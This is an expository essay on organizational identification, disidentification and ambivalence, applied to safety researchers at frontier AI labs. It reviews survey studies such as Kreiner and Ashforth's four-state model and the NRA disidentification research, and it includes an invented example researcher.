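# Ambivalent identification and disidentification among safety researchers at AI labs

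## What it means to identify with an employer, and why safety researchers may be divided

Organizational identification is a person's sense of oneness with an organization, whose traits become part of how the person defines themselves. People with ambivalent identification define themselves partly through an organization and partly against it, and people who disidentify define themselves by their separation from it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

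Someone who endorses that warning and goes back to work the next morning may feel torn about what the company means to them, or may feel little tie to it and stay for the salary or because they think worried people should be close to a dangerous technology. An outsider sees the same behavior in each case. Scholars developed the vocabulary for telling these cases apart before the AI labs existed, much of it by studying people such as college teachers and government scientists.

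### Oneness, commitment and agreement

According to social identity theory, people get part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to. The psychologist Henri Tajfel defined a social identity in 1978 as the part of the self-concept that comes from knowing one belongs to a group, together with the value and feeling one attaches to the membership. The group can be as large as "woman" or as slight as "left-hander", two examples from the chapter *Social identity theory*. How people see their group depends partly on which other group they compare it with. *Identification in Organizations*, a review of the field by Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), cites an experiment in which psychology students thought of intelligence as typical of their own group when compared with art students, and of creativity when compared with physics students. An employee of an AI company might likewise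 see the company as careful compared with a rival and reckless compared with a university laboratory.

Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social Identity Theory and the Organization*, applied social identity theory to the workplace. They defined identification as "the perception of oneness with or belongingness to some human aggregate", and attributed it partly to the group's prestige and distinctiveness and to people's awareness of rival groups. They also criticized earlier writers for confusing identification with commitment, with shared values, and with feelings and behavior that are better seen as its causes or effects.

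Commitment is the hardest of these to distinguish from identification. A committed employee has a positive attitude toward the organization but remains separate from it, while identification blurs that boundary. The management scholar Michael Pratt, quoted by Ashforth and colleagues, linked commitment to the question "How happy or satisfied am I with my organization?" and identification to "How do I perceive myself in relation to my organization?" Committed employees can transfer their attitude to another employer that inspires it, but those who identify with an organization experience its successes and failures as their own. This is why Port Authority staff felt anger and disappointment when the press attacked its image as a humane organization.

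Johnson, Morgeson and Hekman argue in *Cognitive and Affective Identification* that identification and commitment each have a thinking part and a feeling part. They distinguish identification, which is a sense of oneness with the employer, from commitment, which is a bond between separate parties. In practice, the questionnaires for the two overlap. Scores usually correlate strongly, though researchers can separate them statistically, and one widely used commitment scale includes the item "I really feel as if this organization's problems are my own", which sounds much like identification.

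Financial ties to an employer are also distinct from identification with it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave the company and to see its shares lose value. He acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives remained. This precaution addresses a financial reason for staying, but it would not determine whether he came to think of himself as an Anthropic person.

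Job satisfaction is narrower than identification, since a researcher can like the problems, the computing power and their colleagues without regarding the company as part of who they are. Identification also doesn't require agreeing with what the company does. Ashforth and colleagues place "I am a member, and it matters to me" at the core of identification; people who identify with an organization usually, but not always, accept its values and goals, and they probably, but not necessarily, act accordingly. Someone who identifies strongly may even object more to a bad policy than an indifferent colleague does, because the policy reflects on them.

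### Several memberships at once

An employee can identify with more than one thing at work, and psychologists call these things targets of identification. Some are nested, such as a team within a department within a company. Others, such as a profession or a political movement, span employers. Looking back on their article after 35 years, Ashforth and Mael wrote in *Back to the Future* (2024) that they would now give the organization less attention and the other targets more, because the others often matter more.

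People tend to identify more strongly with smaller units, such as their team, than with the company as a whole. Ashforth and colleagues say this is because teammates depend on one another, have more in common and can see the effect of their own work. They add that people may identify more strongly with the company if it has very high status, is close to unique or is under constant threat. The leading AI companies arguably meet all of these conditions, so the usual pattern may not hold there.

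Frontier AI labs train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of their technical staff works to make the models more capable, while safety researchers, usually in separate teams, work to make them safe or to assess their dangers. The safety community extends both inside and outside the labs and is made up of researchers, funders, nonprofits and online forums concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.

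Carlsmith's career shows how one person comes to belong to all three. From 2019 he worked full-time at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he wrote reports on power-seeking AI and on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, according to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*. At Anthropic he works on Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. He argued, with stated uncertainty, that a job inside a lab might be the most useful thing he could do for safety. In the same post he stressed the danger and supported restraint in building more capable systems, so he kept his earlier concern when he changed employers. Someone with this history belonged to the community before joining the company and will probably still belong to it after leaving.

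The memberships can also conflict. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on the risks the company was taking. *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An Anthropic safety researcher who belongs to the AI safety community could read the statement as an attack on their employer by part of that community.

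### Locals and cosmopolitans

Sociologists met this problem in the 1950s, when professionals were moving into large organizations. Alvin Gouldner proposed in 1957 that such employees have one of two identities that their job titles do not reveal. By his criteria, as set out in *Another Round of Cosmopolitans* (Livingston, 2017), "locals" are loyal to the employer, have little commitment to specialized skills, and have a reference group (the people whose standards they judge themselves by) inside the organization. "Cosmopolitans" have little loyalty to the employer, a strong commitment to their skills, and a reference group outside it.

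Gouldner studied 125 teachers, researchers and administrators at a small liberal arts college. *The Local-Cosmopolitan Dimension of Individual Value Orientation* (Warden, 1964) reports that he then found the two categories too coarse and split them into six. Of his four kinds of local, the "dedicated" are committed to the organization because it embodies values they hold, while the "bureaucrats" are loyal to the place itself and care most about its security. Gouldner argues more broadly, in *Cosmopolitan Locals*, that an organization needs both loyalty and expertise and tends to get them from different people.

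Safety researchers resemble cosmopolitans in having a specialized skill and an outside audience, but one who joined a lab because of its stated safety mission is closer to a dedicated local. Both types could oppose the same product launch, but only the dedicated local would object as a member of the company, because the launch betrays the company's own standards. The cosmopolitan would object because it falls short of the field's standards.

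Gouldner put locals and cosmopolitans at opposite ends of one scale. Patterson, in *Cosmopolitan-Local*, argued for two independent dimensions, so that a person can be high on both or on neither. Glaser (1963) had already described people who seemed to be high on both. He reanalyzed eleven-year-old questionnaires from 332 researchers at a government medical research organization, and picked out the 56 percent who rated both freedom to pursue their own ideas and contributing to basic knowledge as of the utmost importance. The share of these highly motivated scientists who spent at least 21 hours a week on their own research was 15 percentage points higher than among the rest. The share who worked long weeks overall was 17 points higher, and they did not neglect their other duties. More of them felt a strong sense of belonging to the organization, and they were more interested in contacts outside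 it.

Glaser's explanation was that this employer and the profession both wanted basic research. In industrial laboratories, where the company wanted products, scientists had to choose between employer and profession. He suggested that if the medical organization turned toward applied work, some of its most motivated researchers would become purely cosmopolitan. The evidence is thin. Glaser called his measures crude and said he was suggesting the idea rather than testing it, and hours worked are a poor measure of how people define themselves. Still, the explanation extends naturally to frontier AI labs, which pursue both safety research and commercial success. Safety researchers have no reason to choose between the two as long as they believe the commercial side funds the safety side, but they do once they stop believing it.

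### Identifying with a leader

People can also identify with a working relationship, such as the one with a manager. Sluss and Ashforth, in *Relational Identity and Identification*, argue that people define themselves partly through such relationships, and that each involves both the other person's role and their character. An engineer may respect a manager as a person but resent having a nontechnical manager. Sluss and Ashforth call such mixtures ambivalent relational identification and think they are common.

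They also propose that an employee who identifies with a leader may come to identify with the company, because the company sustains the relationship, because the leader seems to embody the company, or because the employee adopts the leader's opinions. If so, a quarrel with a founder could damage an employee's tie to the company more than a quarrel with a department head would. That is an inference from the paper, which offers propositions without testing them. The paper also concerns people who work together, whereas most staff at a large lab know the chief executive mainly from memos and interviews, and their feelings may be closer to what people feel about a public figure. Wanting to resemble an admired founder is a different kind of attachment, which the psychologist Herbert Kelman called classical identification.

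### Distrust, disagreement and fear of the race

Public criticism from lab employees tends to mix several complaints. One is distrust of the leaders themselves, which is doubt about whether executives mean what they say and will keep a promise when that becomes difficult. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting winning the technology race above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which relays a story by the news site Axios. This accusation is at least partly about the leaders' priorities.

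A safety researcher can believe a lab's leaders are honest and still disagree with them about how the lab should operate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants. Someone could hold this view without doubting anyone's good faith.

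Fear of an industry-wide race extends beyond any one lab. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's warning that the AI industry had not internalized the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that within a week, chief executives of frontier labs were themselves calling for a slowdown. A researcher who fears the race may therefore fully agree with their own chief executive about it.

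Complaints can be roughly sorted by what would resolve them: new executives, a new policy, or an agreement that also binds the other labs. Someone who identifies strongly with the company can make any of these complaints, and so can someone who never identified with it. It is therefore a mistake to infer disidentification from criticism alone, though an easy one to make when the critic has just resigned.

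### What the evidence can show

Questionnaire studies come closest to measuring identification, disidentification, ambivalent identification and neutral identification (defining oneself neither through an organization nor against it). They test whether these four states are distinct and what tends to accompany each. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether a state came before or after the things that accompany it, and the people surveyed worked or studied outside AI labs, or were members of the public with a view of some organization. Interviews and field studies follow fewer people more closely. They can show how someone lives with a divided attachment for years, or how leaving a role changes the way people describe themselves, but not how common either is.

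The evidence from AI labs is mostly public testimony, such as posts, interviews, open letters and resignation statements. It shows what particular people chose to say, when they said it, and sometimes what they lost by saying it. It does not show how many colleagues kept quiet, and a writer's use of "we" for a former employer is not equivalent to a response on a survey scale that measures identification.

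## The four-part model and the surveys that tested it

Employees who do not feel that the company's successes are their own may be indifferent to the company or ashamed of it. A questionnaire that runs from low to high identification gives both groups the same low score. It also gives similar middling scores to employees who are mildly attached to the company and to those who are strongly drawn to part of what it does and repelled by the rest.

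Earlier theories of organizational identification focused on how people build a positive sense of self from their ties to organizations they view favorably. In *An expanded model of organizational identification*, Elsbach (1999) argued from newer findings that people also define themselves through negative, conflicted and neutral relationships with organizations. The model distinguishes these relationships by adding three states to identification: disidentification, "schizo-identification" and neutral identification. Later researchers call the conflicted state ambivalent identification.

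### Four states instead of one scale

People who disidentify with an organization feel separate from it and also see it in a negative relation to themselves, for instance as a rival. Ashforth and colleagues summarize this as "This is not me". People can disidentify without leaving. Becker and Tausch (2014), writing about groups in general, describe people who objectively still belong to a group but have cut their psychological ties to it, and suggest that this may happen when they perceive a moral conflict with the group.

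People can be ambivalent about the organization as a whole, or they can identify with one aspect, such as its values, and disidentify with another, such as its marketing. Some people with neutral identification never formed an attachment. Others may have stepped back after a bad experience, which Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2013) describe as "once bitten, twice shy" in *Dis-identification in Organizations and Its Role in the Workplace*.

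The four-part model treats identification and disidentification as independent dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a person can be high on both or low on both. Patterson's revision of Gouldner similarly allowed a person to be both a local and a cosmopolitan. The model has four categories: people high only on identification identify, people high only on disidentification disidentify, people high on both are ambivalent, and people low on both are neutral.

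### Measuring the states

Kreiner and Ashforth (2004), in *Evidence toward an expanded model of organizational identification*, surveyed 330 employed adults to see whether their answers would separate into the four states. They measured each state with its own six statements instead of calculating ambivalence and neutrality from the other two scores. A typical statement for identification was "This organization's successes are my successes." For disidentification it was "I am embarrassed to be part of this organization", for ambivalence "I have contradictory feelings about this organization", and for neutrality "I give little thought to the concerns of this organization." Mullins, End and Carlin (2010), in *Validating Kreiner and Ashforth's Organizational Identification Measure in an Engineering Context*, later gave the same statements to staff at an engineering company, who rated their agreement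 from 1 to 5.

Kreiner and Ashforth used confirmatory factor analysis to check that these statements measured four different things. In this method, the researcher specifies in advance which statements belong to which state, calculates how the answers should correlate if that grouping is right, and compares that with the actual correlations. The researcher then merges two of the states and repeats the calculation. If the merged version fits the answers much worse, the two sets of statements were probably measuring different things. Kreiner and Ashforth concluded that all four states were distinct.

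Chang and colleagues repeated part of this test with 304 employees of eight organizations in Taiwan, using only the scales for identification and disidentification. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the model with two states scored .90 and the model with one state .71. Employees' identification and disidentification scores correlated at −.21. Perfect opposites would correlate at close to −1, apart from measurement error, so how strongly these employees identified only weakly predicted how strongly they disidentified. At the engineering company the correlation was −.47, stronger but still far from −1.

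Chang and colleagues emphasized the correlation. They read the original model as treating the four states as independent, and took the correlation as evidence against that. But correlated things can still be distinct, as height and weight are, and their two-state model fit better. The case against a single scale is therefore fairly strong for identification and disidentification, but weaker for the other two states, which their survey left out.

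### What goes with each state

If the states are distinct, they should have different causes, or at least different correlates. Kreiner and Ashforth compared the four scores with features of the organization, the job and the person. Mullins and colleagues report that ambivalence in that survey was associated with conflicting demands within a single job, an inconsistent organizational identity, and "psychological contract breach", the belief that the employer has failed to meet its obligations.

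All three have plausible counterparts at a frontier AI lab. A safety researcher may have to look for dangers in a model and also help release it on schedule. The lab may present itself as both a safety project and a competitor in a race, and it may drop a safety pledge that persuaded the researcher to join. These parallels are inferences, since the respondents in 2004 were employed adults in general.

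Gibney's doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive organizational obstruction* (2007), added another variable, obstruction, which is an employee's belief that the organization gets in the way of their goals and harms their well-being. Gibney compared it with perceived support, the belief that the organization is committed to its employees, and with cynicism, which includes the belief that the organization lacks integrity. The study used two samples, one from an internet survey and one from snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how strongly each belief was associated with each state after controlling for the other beliefs, contract breach and some personal characteristics. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

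| Belief and sample | Identification | Disidentification | Ambivalent | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, internet | .38* | .00 | .10 | −.11 |
| Support, snowball | .27* | .00 | .10 | −.14 |
| Obstruction, internet | .01 | .51* | .38* | .32* |
| Obstruction, snowball | .11 | .30* | .18* | .36* |
| Cynicism, internet | −.40* | .29* | .43* | .29* |
| Cynicism, snowball | −.37* | .47* | .65* | .22* |

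Employees who felt supported identified more but did not disidentify less, while those who felt obstructed disidentified more but did not identify less. *Exploring organizational obstruction and the expanded model of organizational identification* (Gibney, Zagenczyk and colleagues, 2011) reported the same pattern from two studies. In Taiwan, employees who described their managers as abusive also scored higher on disidentification (a correlation of .34), while their identification scores were almost unrelated to it (−.05).

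If this asymmetry also holds for safety researchers, a lab that fails to support them through neglect would mostly weaken their identification with the company, while a lab that obstructs them by blocking or overruling them would lead them to define themselves against it.

The same table is less helpful for separating the last three states from one another, because obstruction and cynicism predicted all three. Contract breach, which Kreiner and Ashforth had linked to ambivalence, remained significant only for ambivalence and only in the snowball sample. Its coefficients for ambivalence and disidentification in that sample were both .16, so there is no real difference between them, even though the second fell short of significance. *Mixed feelings, mixed blessing* provides somewhat better evidence that ambivalence has its own correlates. It included a field study of 564 employees, which found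 that a focus on pursuing gains and a focus on avoiding losses were related differently to identification and to ambivalence. That again separates ambivalence from identification, but not from disidentification.

### Occupations, teams and leaders

All of these surveys measured identification with an employer. A safety researcher could identify with safety research but feel little or no tie to their employer, as Gouldner's cosmopolitans did. *Extending the expanded model of organizational identification to occupations* (2013) tested whether the four states also apply to an occupation, using a survey of 251 customer service representatives at an Indian call center. The answers again separated into four forms. Each form was related to some of the ten personal or situational characteristics and some of the five measures of adjustment, and the patterns differed between forms.

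The result makes it reasonable to ask about attachment to an occupation in the same terms as attachment to an employer. But everyone in the survey did the same job at the same center, so it cannot show how people keep one attachment and lose the other when they change employers. Safety researchers can do similar work at a rival lab, a nonprofit or a university, so they may find it easier than call-center workers to leave the company and stay in the occupation.

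Researchers have also extended the model in other ways. Sluss and Ashforth include both disidentification and ambivalence in their account of working relationships. A symposium called *The Good, the Unconscious, and the Dynamic* (2025) distinguished three kinds of disidentification: from a personal trait, from a role or relationship, and from a group. Its organizers complained that research had focused too much on harmful consequences such as boycotts and workplace deviance. Paffrath (2024) developed measures of "embedded" and "dis-embedded" identification in teams, which cover particular combinations of identification with a subgroup and with the larger group around it. A safety team inside a lab is such a subgroup.

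### An invented researcher with three targets

In this invented example, a researcher on a safety team at a frontier lab rates the four sets of statements from 1 to 5, first for the company, then for its leaders, and then for the safety community.

| Target | Identification | Disidentification | Ambivalent | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Its leaders | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
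| The safety community | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

She feels the company's successes as her own, especially when her team's findings change a release. She is also embarrassed to be part of the company when it releases a model before her team has finished testing. She mostly defines herself against the leaders, though she still respects one of them. She started out in the safety community and, apart from a few irritations, has no quarrel with it.

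Suppose the company's human resources department wants one number for her attachment to the company. It reverses her disidentification score from 4 to 2 and averages this with her identification score of 4, which gives 3, the midpoint of the scale. A colleague who is there for the salary scores 1 on both identification and disidentification. Reversing the second score gives 5, so the colleague's average is also 3, even though she thinks about the company constantly and the colleague hardly thinks about it at all.

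Averaging across targets also hides which ones a person identifies with. Her identification scores of 4, 2 and 5 average about 3.7. Another colleague, who admires the founder and cares little for the company, might score 2, 4 and 5 and have the same average. If the founder left, she might well feel closer to the company, while he might lose his main reason for staying.

Researchers running a real survey would first have to reword Kreiner and Ashforth's statements, which refer to "this organization". The phrase "I am embarrassed to be part of" makes sense for a community but not for a chief executive. They would then have to check that the answers still separate into four states, as the call-center study did for occupations.

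### Is ambivalence a state of its own?

In the example, the high score for ambivalence toward the company could have been predicted from the two scores before it. Chang and colleagues object to the four-part model for this reason. They argue that ambivalence results from two incompatible identities coming together, so it should not count as an independent state. They object similarly to neutral identification, which they regard as opting out of identification altogether.

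If ambivalence is a blend of identification and disidentification, it should be highest among people who score high on both. But in the engineering data, ambivalence correlated .83 with disidentification and −.41 with identification. Mullins and colleagues corrected another of their correlations for measurement error, and the same correction would raise the .83 to about .92. Going by these correlations, the employees who reported contradictory feelings were largely the ones who were embarrassed by the company, and the ambivalence and disidentification questionnaires measured nearly the same thing.

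The company's employees were unusually contented, though, which probably explains part of the overlap. At its main location, identification averaged 4.38 and disidentification 1.18, where 1 is the lowest possible score. When nearly everyone is happy, anyone who develops a complaint moves from wholly positive to mixed feelings, and so becomes both more ambivalent and more disidentified. In a workforce that also included thoroughly alienated people, ambivalence should fall again at the highest levels of disidentification, because those people no longer feel torn. Few or none of the survey's 72 respondents were that alienated.

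The wording of the statements could add to the overlap. Being embarrassed to be part of an organization suggests that a person still feels its conduct reflects on them, which is close to what identification means. Someone who had fully separated from a lab might feel anger or contempt toward it, but not embarrassment. People who are torn may therefore agree with the statement about embarrassment, as well as people who have broken away.

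The statements about ambivalence have the opposite weakness, which is that they need not involve identity. An employee can have contradictory feelings about a company because the pay is good and the hours are bad, without defining themselves through it or against it. A more recent paper, *Ambivalent identification as a moderator of the link between organizational identification*, defines ambivalent identification in one place as mixed feelings toward the firm and in another as identifying and disidentifying at once. In the paper's experiment, 228 employees in the United States imagined working for a paint company. Some read that they did not really identify with it and yet felt torn between loving and hating it. That state of mind is coherent under the first definition but nearly contradictory under the second, which requires them to identify with the company.

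The same paper reports a survey of 198 employees that used short German versions of the scales. A model that kept identification and ambivalence separate fitted better than one that merged them (.97 against .90 on the fit index), so ambivalence is more than a middling level of identification. It is much less certain that ambivalence is more than a mild or early form of disidentification, and the .83 correlation is a reason for doubt.

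A better test would take the lower of each person's identification and disidentification scores, which is high only when both are high, and check whether the ambivalence questionnaire predicts anything that this number does not. If it doesn't, the model does not need ambivalence as a separate state. If it does, the likely reason is that some people with both attachments feel torn and others don't. A researcher who is proud of the lab's science and ashamed of its lobbying may keep the two apart and feel little conflict, while a colleague with the same scores is distressed by it.

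Neutral identification also overlaps with related categories. Mullins and colleagues report that Kreiner and Ashforth found a strong correlation between neutrality and disidentification, and warned that detached employees might be less harmless than the word "neutral" implies. At the engineering company, that correlation was only .34. Both a newcomer who never became attached and a disappointed veteran who has decided to stop caring could agree with the statement about giving little thought to the organization's concerns.

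### What one survey can show about cause

Gibney's results don't show whether employees turn against an organization because it obstructs them, or whether those who already regard it as an opponent are quicker to see a budget cut or a delayed approval as obstruction. A third factor, such as a bad manager, could also produce both the perceived obstruction and the disidentification. Cynicism includes negative feelings toward the organization, so part of its association with disidentification comes from measuring much the same thing twice.

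Spacing the questions out would help, and Chang and colleagues planned to ask about possible causes first, about identification and disidentification a month later, and about outcomes a month after that. All eight organizations refused this schedule because of the administrative burden, so the employees answered all the questions at once.

Mullins and colleagues surveyed people twice, four months apart, and between the two surveys the company announced a proposed change to its pension plan. At the main location, average disidentification rose from 1.18 to 1.55 and neutral identification from 1.26 to 1.45, while identification barely moved, from 4.38 to 4.32. If identification and disidentification were ends of a single scale, a rise in one should have come with a fall in the other, so this result slightly supports the four-part model. It suggests that people can begin to define themselves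 against an employer while they still identify with it.

However, the study was very small. Only 42 people answered both times, 19 at the main location and 23 at the newer one, and no change at the newer location was statistically significant. The study also had no comparison group that had not heard about the pension plan, and Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that scores might drift this much anyway.

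### Whether the states last

The pension study also shows little about how stable the states are within each person. It compared averages, which can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. To measure stability, researchers would need to check whether the people who were most ambivalent in the first survey were still the most ambivalent in the second.

There are theoretical reasons to expect both change and persistence in how employees identify with a company. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish situated identification, a sense of belonging triggered by cues in the immediate situation, from deep identification, which alters how people see themselves more generally. Situated identification can fade when the situation changes, while deep identification should last longer. Ambivalence might be short-lived, because people generally dislike feeling torn and try to resolve it.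 But an employee can only resolve it by changing their view of the company or changing the company itself, and a safety researcher may have good reasons to keep their view and no power to change the company.

The timing of a survey would therefore matter a great deal at an AI lab. Answers given in the week of a prominent resignation might reflect a reaction to the news, while answers given three months later might reflect something closer to a settled identity. A single survey could not distinguish a temporary reaction from a lasting attitude.

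### Who has answered these questionnaires

No study using these scales with AI lab staff appears to have been published, although an internal or little-noticed one may exist. The model has had few tests. Besides the engineers, the call-center workers and the employees in Taiwan, the people surveyed include 228 staff of homes for the elderly. *Identity and stress* (Ciampa, Steffens and colleagues, 2019) studied these staff for signs of exhaustion.

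Ashforth and colleagues argue that both identification and disidentification become more likely when members widely share a clear idea of what their organization stands for, because they have something definite to embrace or reject. A lab with a well-known mission gives its staff more to define themselves by than most engineering firms do. High scores on both scales could therefore be more common at such a lab than among the contented engineers, where they must have been rare.

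Finding out would be difficult. The researchers in Taiwan reached their participants through line managers, and even if promised anonymity, a safety researcher might hesitate to say in an employer's survey that they are embarrassed to work there. On a small team, a job title and a start date could identify someone. A survey of current staff would also miss anyone who had already resigned because of disidentification.

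## Studies of people who define themselves against an organization

Kreiner and Ashforth's statements would not suit people who have resigned, because someone who has quit a company cannot be embarrassed "to be part of" it. Two earlier papers studied disidentification among members of the public, few of whom had joined the organization in question. *Defining Who You Are by What You're Not* (Elsbach and Bhattacharya, 2001) focused on the National Rifle Association (NRA), a membership organization that opposes gun control in the United States.

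Elsbach explained in HealthDay's *I've Gotta Be Me by Hating You* (2001) why the researchers chose the National Rifle Association (NRA). They wanted an organization that people were sure to define themselves against, which Elsbach thought required a well-known ideology. The NRA also had many admirers, so a random survey would probably reach people on both sides. Elsbach expected the findings to apply to organizations across the political spectrum, such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

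### What the focus groups found

The first of the paper's two studies was qualitative. The researchers followed media coverage of the NRA and held three focus groups in Atlanta with 27 people, 11 men and 16 women, who said they saw themselves as separate or disconnected from the NRA. They used this material to define disidentification as a self-perception that combines cognitive separation from an organization with a negative relation to it, such as being its rival or enemy.

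Disidentification requires a negative relation to an organization as well as separation from it, because most people are separate from most organizations and never think about them. The negative relation makes the separation part of how a person describes themselves. INFORMS's *Negative Perception of NRA, Controversial Organizations Helps Many Maintain a Positive Identity* (2001), an announcement from the journal's publisher, quotes one participant as saying of the NRA, "I can't even comprehend what they're thinking".

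Disidentification in this sense goes further than disagreement. Elsbach told HealthDay that people who knew something about the NRA might oppose its views without disidentifying with it, because they had a more complex understanding of it.

Elsbach and Bhattacharya proposed two motives for defining oneself against an organization. People want to stand out in a good way, for instance as someone who cares about gun deaths, and they want to avoid being taken for the kind of person they associate with the organization. The causes the researchers found fit these motives. Participants thought the NRA's values conflicted with their own, and they feared that other people would assume they agreed with it or belonged to it. They were also more likely to reject the NRA if they believed that all its members thought alike about gun control, and if they had little personal experience of those members.

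INFORMS also describes how disidentification can begin with rejecting a practice and only later extend to the organization itself, as when charges of racial discrimination led many people to associate the restaurant chain Denny's with discrimination in general. Some participants said they were likely to boycott companies that supported the NRA or donate to its opponents. Others, who couldn't take direct action, said they spoke out against the NRA.

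Everyone in the focus groups already felt separate from the NRA, so the researchers could not use the groups to compare disidentifiers with supporters or with people who don't care. The second study, a mail survey, allowed that comparison.

### The survey of 405 people

For the survey in *Us Versus Them* (2002), Bhattacharya and Elsbach mailed questionnaires, with a dollar enclosed, to a random sample of 1,000 households in a large southeastern city. Of the 962 that arrived, 531 came back completed. The researchers dropped 126 people who said they were "not at all familiar" with the NRA, which left 405. Seventy percent of these were professionals or managers.

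This is evidently the same survey that the 2001 paper used to test its framework. INFORMS gives the same 405 usable replies for that paper, from the same area, with the same age range and mix of occupations. The two papers' agreement therefore does not count as a replication, since both analyze the same answers.

The survey measured identification and disidentification with three statements each, which people rated from 1 to 5. One identification statement was "The NRA's successes are my successes", and the matching disidentification statement was "The NRA's failures are my successes." Someone can agree with the second without ever having belonged to the organization, so the disidentification statements would suit a former employee better than Kreiner and Ashforth's. They also come closer to describing a rival or an enemy.

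People who scored above 3 on identification counted as identifiers, those who scored above 3 on disidentification as disidentifiers, and everyone else as neutral. This gave 55 identifiers, 57 disidentifiers and 293 neutrals. The paper's introduction mentions 50 disidentifiers, but the groups only add up to 405 with 57. The neutral category is broad, covering people with mild or middling opinions as well as those with none. It included 11 of the survey's 21 NRA members.

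Nobody scored above 3 on both scales, so by this standard the survey found no one who was ambivalent. Outsiders may have less to feel torn about, as they have no friends in the organization and no work there to be proud of. The wording also made ambivalence hard to express. The identification scale includes the statement that praise of the NRA feels like a personal compliment, and the disidentification scale includes the statement that it feels like a personal insult. Even a deeply divided person might hesitate to agree with both. Still, the two scales were not perfect opposites, since a statistical model that treated them that way fitted the answers significantly worse.

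The rest of the questionnaire covered what had shaped people's view of the NRA and what they had done about it. The table shows each group's average score.

| Statements about | Identifiers | Disidentifiers | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own values having shaped one's view | 4.08 | 4.50 | 3.88 |
| Personal experience having shaped it | 3.41 | 2.66 | 2.88 |
| The NRA's reputation having shaped it | 3.04 | 3.30 | 2.77 |
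| Having spoken publicly about the NRA | 3.56 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Having volunteered, donated or joined a group, for or against it | 2.84 | 2.10 | 2.01 |

Bhattacharya and Elsbach summarize the first two rows by saying that identification is related to personal experience and disidentification to values. Disidentifiers scored 0.42 points higher than identifiers on values and 0.75 points lower on experience. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted them. They expected values to matter more to disidentifiers because earlier experiments suggested that people's desire to differ from a group they dislike is stronger than their desire to resemble one they like. They expected experience to matter less to disidentifiers because familiarity tends to moderate people's judgments.

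Identifiers also gave their values more credit than their experience (4.08 to 3.41). Unlike disidentifiers, though, they gave their experience some credit as well.

The survey is also weaker evidence than it may seem that people who know an organization least are the quickest to define themselves against it. Disidentifiers scored only 0.22 points below neutrals on experience, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. The statements measured whether experiences had affected a person's view, not how much contact the person had had. A man who has several cousins in the NRA, but disliked it before he met them and still does, would score low. If disidentifiers do have less contact, they may be avoiding the organization because they already dislike it.

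The differences between the groups are real but do not predict much about any one person. Using all five scales, the researchers correctly assigned 76.3 percent of people to their groups, compared with the 73.3 percent they reported for assigning everyone to the largest group.

### Talking and acting

Identifiers and disidentifiers spoke publicly about the NRA to nearly the same extent, and both did so far more than neutrals. But on the scale for action, disidentifiers scored about the same as neutrals, while identifiers scored well above both. Bhattacharya and Elsbach concluded that disidentifiers, unlike identifiers, talk about their beliefs but don't act on them. They had predicted that the two groups would act equally, and the difference comes from a single survey, but it held when they removed NRA members from the analysis.

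Elsbach and Bhattacharya's 2001 paper reported that disidentification can lead people to take action, but it counted voicing an opinion as action, along with volunteering. It therefore contradicts the other paper less than it seems to. Both papers report that disidentifiers speak out, but they differ on whether disidentifiers do anything more demanding.

The survey is less decisive on that question than the phrase "only identifiers take action" implies. The identifiers' average of 2.84 was below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical identifier did not report doing much either. The scale covered volunteering, donating and joining, but not boycotts, which focus group participants had mentioned. The paper also says that disidentifiers are unlikely to write to senators or attend rallies, but the action scale covered neither.

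Opportunity may explain much of the gap. The NRA had more than four million members and a budget of $150 million, so a supporter who wanted to join or donate knew where to go. An opponent first had to find a gun control group and like it enough to give it money. Before they saw their results, Bhattacharya and Elsbach wrote that the amount of action might depend on how easy it was and on the size of the two sides. The pattern could also differ for other organizations. Saraeva's doctoral thesis on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which drew on 735 UK citizens, found particularly strong links between people's behavior toward an organization and their identification or disidentification with it.

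### Opposing one organization without joining another

People can define themselves against the NRA without aligning themselves with a gun control group. Elsbach described this attitude as "I don't perceive myself as connected to any one gun control organization", but clearly separated from the NRA. Only six of the disidentifiers in the survey belonged to an organization that opposed the NRA.

That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because people can identify with an organization without joining it, and only 10 of the 55 identifiers were NRA members. People's motives for rejecting the NRA provide a better argument. Someone who wants to be seen as different from gun enthusiasts, or who worries about being mistaken for one, can make the difference clear by rejecting the NRA. Identifying with a second organization would not make it any clearer and might cause other embarrassments. Bhattacharya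 and Elsbach add that even indifference can sometimes threaten a person's identity. Someone whose friends would take silence about the NRA as approval has a reason to reject it openly, whether or not any other group is worth joining.

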